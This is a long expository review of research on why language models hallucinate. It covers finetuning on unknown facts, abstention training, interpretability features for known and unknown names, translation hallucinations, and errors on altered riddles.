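Hallucinations are often full of detail, even when they come from a default guess. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the Llama 2 model trained with finetuning alone described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right, since it was a television series with puppets.

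The likely explanation is that the default guess is a distribution over possible texts, and a user sees only one sample from it. Plot summaries can't be averaged the way numbers can, and each summary in the finetuning data names particular characters and places, so the sample will name some too. The title also gives the model a little information, enough to suggest a character called Sam. On this account, the model keeps the expected kind of answer and fills in plausible details.

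This is an inference from the experiments with short answers. Kang and colleagues chose multiple-choice and trivia questions because the spread of answers is much harder to measure precisely in free text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis on how training changes a model's responses, offers the related hypothesis that a model reuses phrases that suited one context in another where they are wrong. Its example is a nonexistent software function, `sklearn.metrics.fscore`, whose name resembles the wording tutorials use for a real measure, the F1-score.

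Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained a small model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. Early in training, the model learned how common each value was but not which person it belonged to. Its loss matched that of an ideal model with no knowledge of individuals. At that stage, the model would give a person a specific, plausible birthplace and university, but these would usually be wrong.

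But the model stopped falling back on a default guess for unknown people as it began to learn facts about individuals. Its loss on 16,000 people missing from the training data rose above the no-knowledge level because it gave too much probability to particular wrong values, although it was still less confident than it was about people it had seen. So a model that learns to link names to facts can also link new names to wrong values, perhaps because they resemble names it knows.

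This result is evidence against the simple idea that a model falls back on the general spread of answers whenever it lacks a fact. It doesn't contradict the 2024 experiments, because this model had received no finetuning. A model may need examples of unfamiliar questions to learn a default for them, and this model's pretraining data contained only people it could eventually learn about.

### What happens when finetuning teaches new facts

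Finetuning on unfamiliar facts can also damage a model's answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, with ten different sets of examples, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the finetuning data.

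The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions was best when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and it fell as the model learned the rest. They summarised the relationship as

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

where accuracy is in percent, *k* is the share of the finetuning data made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *u* is the same share for unknown examples. In the most extreme case, all the finetuning facts were unknown. Accuracy on facts that the pretrained model had known well was 95.6% when training stopped early, and 55.8% when it continued until the model had learned everything.

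Learning unfamiliar facts could also cause errors on other kinds of questions. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could lead to errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. That would fit well with the default guess, since a model whose unfamiliar training examples all have specific answers should learn to give specific answers to unfamiliar questions.

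Later experiments favour another explanation for the lost facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points when the finetuning data included unknown facts, but stayed stable when it contained only known ones. They then taught a model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

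A million invented places with lifelike names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the same number with codes for names lowered it by at most 4. If the cause were simply a habit of answering unfamiliar questions, the two drops should be similar. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. Lifelike names with pieces of code mixed in gave intermediate results, which supports this conclusion. However, a habit of answering could also spread more easily between similar names, so the experiment rules out a uniform habit more clearly than one that depends on similarity.

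They also reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model during finetuning for moving away from the probabilities that an earlier copy of itself gave. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose a mechanism that resembles a default guess. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on facts about invented people and measured how much of the model's attention, which is how it draws on earlier words, went to the person's name. Training on unknown facts reduced attention to the name, and accuracy fell with it. A model that attends less to the name has to rely more on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone. When the researchers penalised changes in attention during training, the model made fewer errors on the kind of fact that had been unknown.

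Training did the most harm when every fact of one kind was unknown, such as every university, even if those facts were a small part of the data. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Finishing the training with known facts repaired much of the damage. But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed stable when their small model learned about new people, and they attribute its errors to changes in the layers that store facts. The role of attention may therefore depend on the model or the training data.

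These experiments count errors on facts that a model knew before finetuning, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions it could not answer in the first place. The evidence for interference therefore doesn't refute the default-guess explanation. A developer who adds unfamiliar facts to the finetuning data may both damage the model's old knowledge and teach it to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer.

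### Training models to abstain

The simplest remedy is to relabel the unknown examples. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% of all questions before the change. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, to about 36%, because the model had learned to decline some questions it could have answered.

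Reinforcement learning can make abstention more selective. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and compared a reward of −1 for abstaining with a reward of 0. The experiment is similar to the earlier one with Llama 2 but uses newer models. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents, averaged over four question sets.

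| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Finetuning on true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Finetuning with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Both reinforcement learning results are consistent with Kang and colleagues' account. The model stopped abstaining when abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained on nearly half the questions and lost few correct answers. Relabelling led to almost as much abstention, but only 37% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 60% after reinforcement learning.

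The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers, as in tests with a stated confidence threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies the same rule to training. If a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 100 gives 99%. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the method of Wei and colleagues for keeping the threshold at 50% however difficult the training questions are, and proposes a reward for abstaining that changes with the model's success rate.

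A reward that permits abstention can also make a model abstain too often. The training method compares several sampled responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score highest and are reinforced. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all of them score the same and the model learns nothing more from that question. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that it can keep accuracy from improving or even lower it.

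*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that training that rewards only correct answers made models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. Adding unsolvable artificial maths problems to the training data reduced this effect. Of these remedies, this one is the most relevant to questions about invented things, because the model should abstain from both kinds of question however much it knows.

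It is less clear how well abstention carries over to new kinds of questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with penalties that depended on a stated confidence threshold. They varied three features of the reinforcement learning and found no consistent gain from any of them, though each run used only 504 questions. A separate component that learned to judge the model's answers let through more answers than a filter based on the model's own confidence (30.9% of questions versus 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% versus 23.0%).

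When Terven and colleagues applied the same component to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstained. Both sets consist of ordinary questions with real answers, so this was a much smaller change than switching to invented festivals or accidents.

Differences in finetuning could still help explain why, on PhantomBench, Llama 3.1 8B described few invented things and Gemma 3 12B described most of them. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta kept the finetuning examples for Llama 3 in line with what the models had learned in pretraining, which should make unsupported answers less common. But the larger Llama 3.3 model described about half of the invented terms, so this can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would be to finetune copies of one model on different responses to unfamiliar questions and then ask each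 copy about the same invented names.

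## How a model decides whether it recognises a name

Finetuning can teach a model to abstain selectively only if something inside the model differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Researchers have found features that respond to names the model has facts about, and others that respond to names it doesn't recognise. Changing these features can make a model fabricate an answer or withhold one. The first evidence came from small open models, and a more detailed account from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

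### Features for known and unknown names

At each token, a layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, 2,304 of them in Google's Gemma 2 2B. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here *x* is the list, *b* is a constant and *d*ⱼ is the direction for feature *j*. The strength *a*ⱼ is zero for most features on any one token. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding α*d*ⱼ to *x* while it runs, and then check how the output changes.

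Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They asked Gemma 2 models for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

They then scored each feature by the difference in how often it was active on the two groups. For example, a feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7 as an unknown-name feature. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so one that responded only to obscure films would rank low. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers.

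The top unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The top known-name feature responded to the real versions. The altered titles consist of familiar words, like many names in PhantomBench, so unusual spelling can't fully explain the response. Ferrando and colleagues also checked whether the features just tracked how predictable each token was, and found almost no correlation.

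The features miss many unfamiliar names, though. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, Gemma 2 2B's unknown-name feature was active for 53% of titles and its known-name feature for 6%, so at least 41% of titles activated neither. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the known-name feature was active for 22% of titles. Some of these titles may have appeared in the training data in other contexts, which would explain part of the false recognition.

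### What the features do to refusal and recall

Google finetuned the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline some questions it can't answer. When Ferrando and colleagues steered the 2B chat model with the unknown-name feature, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it refused far fewer. The known-name feature had a smaller effect on the refusal rate, but the model could still make up an answer when they turned this feature up, as it did for a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, that it normally declined.

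The autoencoders were trained only on the pretrained model, yet their features changed the chat model's refusals. Finetuning therefore seems to have used a distinction that pretraining already produced. If so, teaching a model to abstain may partly mean connecting this distinction to the right response.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts about a name. Some attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, retrieve these facts. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two such heads in Gemma 2 2B promoted words including "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and steering with the known-name feature increased it.

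An unfamiliar name can thus both make refusal more likely and weaken retrieval. If the model answers anyway, it has to rely more on the rest of the question. This resembles the finetuned model in which Dang and colleagues found reduced attention to people's names.

Only some of these results carried over to other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-name feature increased refusals, but the known-name feature did not reduce them. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-ranked feature did so in nine.

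### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how such features work together. Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used it to draw attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token, and traces which features made that token more or less likely and which earlier features activated them. Because the graphs describe the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graphs' predictions by changing features in the original model.

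The first example is Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. The model completes the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". This looks like a default guess, since the sentence calls for a sport and the name gives no clue which one. But when a user asks for a one-word answer to which sport Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him.

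In the graph for the apology, features related to sports push the model to name a sport, but "can't answer" features outweigh them and lead it to apologise. The "can't answer" features get part of their input from features that are active in almost any dialogue between a user and the assistant, which suggests that refusal is on by default.

Features for unfamiliar names further strengthen the "can't answer" features. The unfamiliar-name features receive input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names, so they too may be on by default whenever a name appears.

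The model's "can't answer" features are active by default and must be suppressed before it can answer. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

Refusing by default works well for invented names because no training set could include them all. Only recognised names switch the refusal off, and a name the model has never encountered has no features of its own that could do this.

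### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

The default can fail when recognising a name switches it off too readily. Lindsey and colleagues compared two requests for the title of a paper. One was for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of their study, and the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The "known answer" features were inactive and the "can't answer" features were active, as with Batkin.

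The other request was about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active, though more weakly, and suppressed the "can't answer" features.

Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in each case to see whether the answer changed too.

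| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Turn up the "known" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | Turn down the "known answer" features | The model sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Turn up the "unknown name" features | The model does not refuse |
| Josh Batson | Turn up the "known answer" features | The "can't answer" features weaken and the model hallucinates |
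| Andrej Karpathy | Turn the "known" features well down | The "can't answer" features strengthen and the model eventually refuses |

The Karpathy result is the most informative, because the fabrication occurred naturally and the researchers could remove it. It supports their explanation that the model answered because it recognised the name, even though it lacked the fact. The experiment doesn't show whether the model never stored the title of a paper by Karpathy or stored one but failed to retrieve it.

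This failure does not require out-of-distribution input. People often ask what a well-known researcher has written, and Karpathy's name appears in plenty of text. But recognition depends largely on the name, not on whether the model has learned the particular fact needed to answer. Training data can include a great deal about someone's work and nothing about their birthday, yet questions about either contain the same familiar name.

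Once the model has started to answer, it tends to produce something plausible. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that in about 40% to 70% of wrong answers to factual questions, the person or thing the model named was more popular than the correct one. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a more famous director. In 20% to 40% of cases, the wrong answer also appeared alongside the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. The ImageNet paper fits this pattern because it is very well known in Karpathy's field.

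A stricter standard for recognition might have prevented the Karpathy error, because the "known" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. But it could also make the model decline questions it can answer about moderately famous people. One example isn't enough to tell how often a model recognises a name without knowing the fact it was asked for.

### When the name is unfamiliar but the model answers anyway

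Fabrications about invented names must have a different cause, since there is no real knowledge of the person to suppress refusal. The model may falsely recognise the name. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up control names. Leading models did better in Li and Shi's paired comparisons of invented names, but the two studies used different models and questions. Neither study examined internal features, so a claim to recognise a name doesn't prove that "known" features were active.

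A model's internal activity can also reflect that a name is unfamiliar even when the model doesn't decline to answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied real and invented Polish names in 12 models from four families: Bielik and PLLuM, which are adapted to Polish, and Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Internal activity differed between real and invented names in all four families. Yet when Brzezinka collected 400 answers about invented names from the largest model in each family, only Gemma 4 12B ever declined, in 246 cases. The other three never declined, either for these names or in 1,200 answers about real ones.

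Even Gemma's refusals depended on more than familiarity. It declined 52% to 64% of questions about people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. A model with this caution might refuse to describe an invented athlete but readily describe an invented town.

Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 12B along the average difference between its activity on known and unfamiliar athletes. Pushing the activity for known athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing it the other way for unfamiliar or invented athletes lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal but garbled the text. Brzezinka tested only 42 athletes in each group and used the same athletes to find the direction, so the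 effect might be smaller on new names.

The signal for familiarity was similar in Polish and English. In six Bielik and Gemma 4 models, Brzezinka translated the question between the two languages but left the name unchanged. A simple classifier trained on the model's activity in one language kept 96% to 101% of its performance in the other. When the names were new as well, it kept 98% to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in the Gemma ones. This is decent evidence that the signal depends more on the name than on the wording around it, but it doesn't show what happens when the name itself is translated or written in another script.

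Refusal isn't the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3 1.7B, including 153 about obscure facts that its training data probably contained. The model refused none of the obscure questions and got about two-thirds of them wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. Nearly all of those questions mentioned a year, so the date may have triggered the refusals more than any lack of recognition did.

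Kazei found no distinct feature for fabrication in this model. The model seemed to make up answers through its ordinary answering process when it lacked the fact. Steering towards refusal made most fabricated answers begin like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the opening words without steering had the same success rate. Steering the other way turned most refusals into fabrications and left correct answers intact. The direction Kazei used for steering therefore seems to control how a response begins, without adding or removing knowledge.

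Abstention can also start too late to prevail. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the competition with a margin computed before the model writes anything:

Δ = *z*(answer) − *z*(abstain)

The margin is the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer minus the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so by the softmax formula the answering token was exp(3.25), or about 26, times as probable as the abstaining one.

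In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, parts of the earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and parts of the later layers weakened it, often by too little to reverse it. The net result favoured answering for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Those questions had no definite answer or came with documents that lacked the necessary information, so they test abstention in general, not name recognition.

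Whether a model hallucinates also depends on which fact it is asked for. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that models fabricate more when a single linear formula can convert their representation of a subject into their representation of the answer. The relation between a star and its constellation is of this kind, so a model asked about a made-up star called Bolo-03459 can apply the usual formula and arrive at a plausible constellation. Models refuse more often when no such formula fits well. This could help explain why PhantomBench's hallucination rates varied so much between questions about the same invented name, though PhantomBench did not measure linearity.

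These routes to fabrication need different fixes. A model that registers a name as unfamiliar but never declines may only need finetuning that teaches it to decline when a name is unfamiliar. The same finetuning would help less with names the model falsely recognises, and even less with the Karpathy problem, where the model correctly recognises the name.

### How much of the decision these features explain

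Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about their circuit. They estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish are successes. Their interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, which suggests that the graphs leave out part of the mechanism. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain effects on attention like those Ferrando and colleagues found.

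Strong steering can produce strange results too. Ferrando and colleagues steered at about twice the normal size of the model's internal activity. They asked Gemma 2 2B where Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player it doesn't know, was born. Without steering, it answered Berlin. With the unknown-name feature at a strength of 400, it replied that it couldn't find any information. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his name to "Leo Barnhart".

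Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the two features from Gemma 2 2B matter at the values they normally take. They first reproduced the original effect. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions. They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. A value near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A value beyond any they had observed in normal use raised it by 12 points.

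They also swapped values between matched questions. Let *A*ᵤ be the abstention rate for unknown names and *A*ₖ the rate for known ones. If *A*ₖ′ is the rate for known names after each receives the feature's value from a matched unknown name, the share of the normal difference that the feature reproduces is

(*A*ₖ′ − *A*ₖ) / (*A*ᵤ − *A*ₖ)

The unknown-name feature reproduced 12% of the normal 27.7-point difference, or about 3.4 points, and the known-name feature reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. As a check, Che and Li ran a similar test on a direction for refusing instructions and found a 29-point increase while keeping the direction within its normal range, so their approach can detect the effect of a normal-sized change.

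The weak results could mean that single features capture too little of the model's information about a name. Che and Li therefore repeated the swap with the average difference between known and unknown names, which combines many features. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the unknown value reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but giving unknown names the known value removed only 7%. The unknown value was therefore nearly enough to cause abstention, but replacing it did little to prevent it, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%.

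A second experiment gave a similar result for recall. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as the abbreviation "BFP4F". Copying the model's whole internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none. So the information that helped the model answer was in its internal state at the name, but not in this feature.

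A feature can respond reliably to invented names without affecting refusal. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), by Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, one feature in Gemma 2 2B was active for 88% of invented names, such as the country "Norlandia", and for no real ones. Making it up to 50 times as strong changed no refusals. Steering along the average difference in activations between invented and real names made the model fabricate more, whereas Brzezinka used a similar kind of direction to control refusals almost completely in Gemma 4 12B. The two experiments differed in model, layer and type of question, and it isn't clear which of these caused the different results.

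The basic distinction between known and unknown names appears in at least one larger, more recent model. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a comparable feature in the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown names with a score of 0.814, where chance is 0.5. But Che and Li report that steering the model with that feature didn't improve its calibration, and that removing several features at once made it hallucinate more.

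## Fluent answers to altered tasks in translation and reasoning

A model can give a fluent but wrong answer because the task is unusual, even if every name in the prompt is familiar. For example, the prompt may change one detail of a famous riddle or combine familiar steps in a new order. Researchers first measured this problem in machine translation, where anyone who reads both languages can compare the output with the source.

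### Translation outside the training domain

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences. They tested it on medical text and on text from software, law, film subtitles and the Koran. Given the German for "But be subtle about it", the system produced a sentence about how a drug behaves in patients with kidney problems.

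The paper's main author rated 100 translations from each domain without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but failed to convey the source.

| Translation | Medical text | Other domains, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |

The statistical system, an older design that pieces together translations of short phrases, also did badly outside medicine. It failed to convey the source's meaning in 57% of cases, compared with 84% for the neural system. But most of its failures were in broken English, which a reader would notice.

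Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to how the systems work. The statistical system has to account for every part of the source sentence. The neural system is a language model that generates English based on an internal representation of the German. If that representation is unlike any from training, the model can still produce good English that hardly depends on it. The result is a little like a default guess, since it is a typical training sentence.

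Unfamiliar vocabulary was part of the problem. About 18% to 20% of the words in the software, Koran and subtitle tests had never appeared in training, compared with 2.4% in the medical test. Yet the system translated software text much better than the other two, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The new domains could be translated better with broader training data. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, a system trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 on the four non-medical ones, compared with 11.7 for the original system.

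### How one wrong word leads to the next

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, traced some of these hallucinations to exposure bias, a mismatch between how a model is trained and how it is used. During training, the model predicts each word of a translation from the source and the correct preceding words, so it is never exposed to its own mistakes. In use, it has to continue from its own output instead.

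In one of the paper's examples, the system, again trained on medical text, translated the Koran sentence "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" (roughly, "So do not listen to the deniers") as "Do not drive or use machines". The paper gives only the output, but the likely steps are as follows.

1. In training, the model sees many medicine leaflets that warn patients not to drive or use machines. The English words before each gap are always correct, so they are an excellent guide to the next word. After "Do not drive or use", the model hardly needs the German to predict "machines".
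2. In use, the German word "nicht" makes "Do not" a reasonable start.
3. The next word should come from "höre" (listen). But the model relies heavily on the English so far, and in leaflets "Do not" often leads to "drive".
4. The model now treats "Do not drive" as a correct beginning and completes the warning. Only the negation survives from the source.

Wang and Sennrich tested this account by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the correct English translation of a source sentence and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that the two probabilities were similar, so an output that started badly was at very little further disadvantage.

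This can make a hallucination the most probable output overall. Suppose a faithful translation has six tokens, with a probability of 0.3 for the first and 0.4 for each of the others, giving a total of 0.3 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.003. A memorised medical sentence of the same length might start with a probability of only 0.03 but get 0.8 for every later token, giving 0.03 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.010. A program that keeps only the best first token will follow the faithful translation, while one that keeps many candidates and compares them at the end will choose the medical sentence. In line with this, Wang and Sennrich found hallucination rates outside the training domain of 27% to 28% when the program kept one candidate and 37% to 39% when it kept 50.

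They also trained the model on its own output. The model wrote several complete translations of each sentence, and training made the better ones more probable. With four candidates kept, hallucinations outside the training domain fell from 33–35% to 26–29%. Inside the domain, the rate had been only 1–2% before this training. Exposure bias therefore seems to be a cause, but most of the hallucinations remained after training that avoids it.

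In pretraining, language models still learn to predict each word from correct preceding words. Reinforcement learning then trains them on their own responses, which may reduce the problem, although the translation experiments don't test this. Another approach is to show the model faulty text during training. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each token of a summary as correct or corrupted. The models then wrote more faithful summaries of documents unlike those in training, and the method also helped with translation.

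### Translation by newer models

Hallucination is now rare in translation between well-supported languages. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) ran half a million English news sentences through a translation model built on Llama 2. An automatic detector flagged 0.01% of the German translations and 0.46% of the Chinese ones, with Czech, Icelandic and Russian in between. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 2%, because a detector set to catch severe errors may miss milder ones. Further training on pairs of hallucinated and corrected translations cut the rates by 96% on average.

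Hallucination is much worse for some languages with little text online. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports frequent hallucinations when language models translated Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, into English. In many cases the models hallucinated the output for a whole test set of medical conversations. Some of the translations had religious themes, and others were new sentences built around one word of the source. The medical conversations were the unfamiliar material for these models, whereas medicine was the only domain the 2019 system could handle.

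It is less certain that scarce data raises hallucination rates in general. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a study of more than a hundred language pairs in which hallucinations occurred mainly in languages with little data. It also describes a study of 30 languages that found no notable correlation between the amount of data and the hallucination rate. The second study covered language models' output more generally, so the two may have measured different problems.

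### When a familiar pattern overrides the prompt

A model can solve the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead by repeating the usual answer, that the two weigh the same. That answer is wrong if the question is changed to *two* pounds of feathers and a pound of lead, even though every word is familiar and the comparison is easier. To answer correctly, the model has to rely more on the one changed word than on the question's strong resemblance to the riddle.

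Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call this kind of failure inference misalignment. They define it as a mismatch between the answer that the prompt supports and the answer favoured by strong associations learned in training. In their theory, a prompt contains cues, which they call keys, and each key suggests a task. The model's answer is a weighted mixture:

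*P*(*y* | *z*) = Σ *P*(*k*, *t* | *z*) · *P*(*y* | *z*; *k*, *t*)

Here *z* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, and the sum runs over all pairs of a key *k* and a task *t*. In the altered riddle, the feathers and lead suggest the task of reciting the well-known answer, while the word "two" suggests comparing the weights.

The theory's main result is that the wrong answer is more likely than the right one if its key and task are common enough in the training data. Suppose the riddle pattern is 20 times as common as the comparison pattern. If the wording of the prompt favours comparison by a factor of 5, the riddle is still 4 times as likely. If the wording favours comparison by a factor of 100, comparison is 5 times as likely. The basic theorem assumes that the wording doesn't shift the balance at all, so the result follows almost automatically. A more general version allows the wording to shift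 it by a limited factor, as in this example. The size of that factor for real prompts has to be measured.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea with two sets of questions. The first has 2,925 questions, each about a pair of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. One example describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model might choose Einstein because he is so closely associated with special relativity.

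The researchers also asked a separate question about each scientist to check whether the model knew the decisive facts. If a model answered both correctly but then chose the wrong scientist, missing knowledge was probably not the reason. In another condition, they included profiles of both scientists in the prompt.

| Model and setting | Wrong with names only | Wrong with profiles | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
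|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |

Gemini's error rate may be low partly because Gemini helped write the questions. But every model made a large share of its errors on questions where it could state the relevant facts when asked directly. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot but barely helped the other two.

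The evidence that common patterns *cause* these errors is weaker. In all eight settings, errors were less frequent when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what we would expect if a well-known name were enough to cause them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from particular associations, such as between a person and an award, and not from fame in general. They may be right, but they had no access to the training data and so couldn't count the associations. The success with profiles also suggests that the models could use the decisive fact once they no longer had to recall who it applied to.

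The second set is closer to the feathers riddle because the prompt contains everything needed to answer. It has 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option would not work. For example, a user needs to document a road toll for payroll. Payroll only scans receipts, but the toll agency requires the original for a refund, so the user should give payroll a copy. One model chose the original. Gemini was wrong on 3.6% of these questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek, without reasoning, on 36.4%. A similar question from the paper asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances usually call for it, but the user needs to bring the car to have it washed.

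Hu and colleagues designed the questions to be tempting, so these rates don't indicate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Each question also has only two options, one of which is the tempting answer, so almost any error counts as choosing it. A model that was merely confused would produce the same result as one that followed a familiar pattern.

### New combinations of familiar steps

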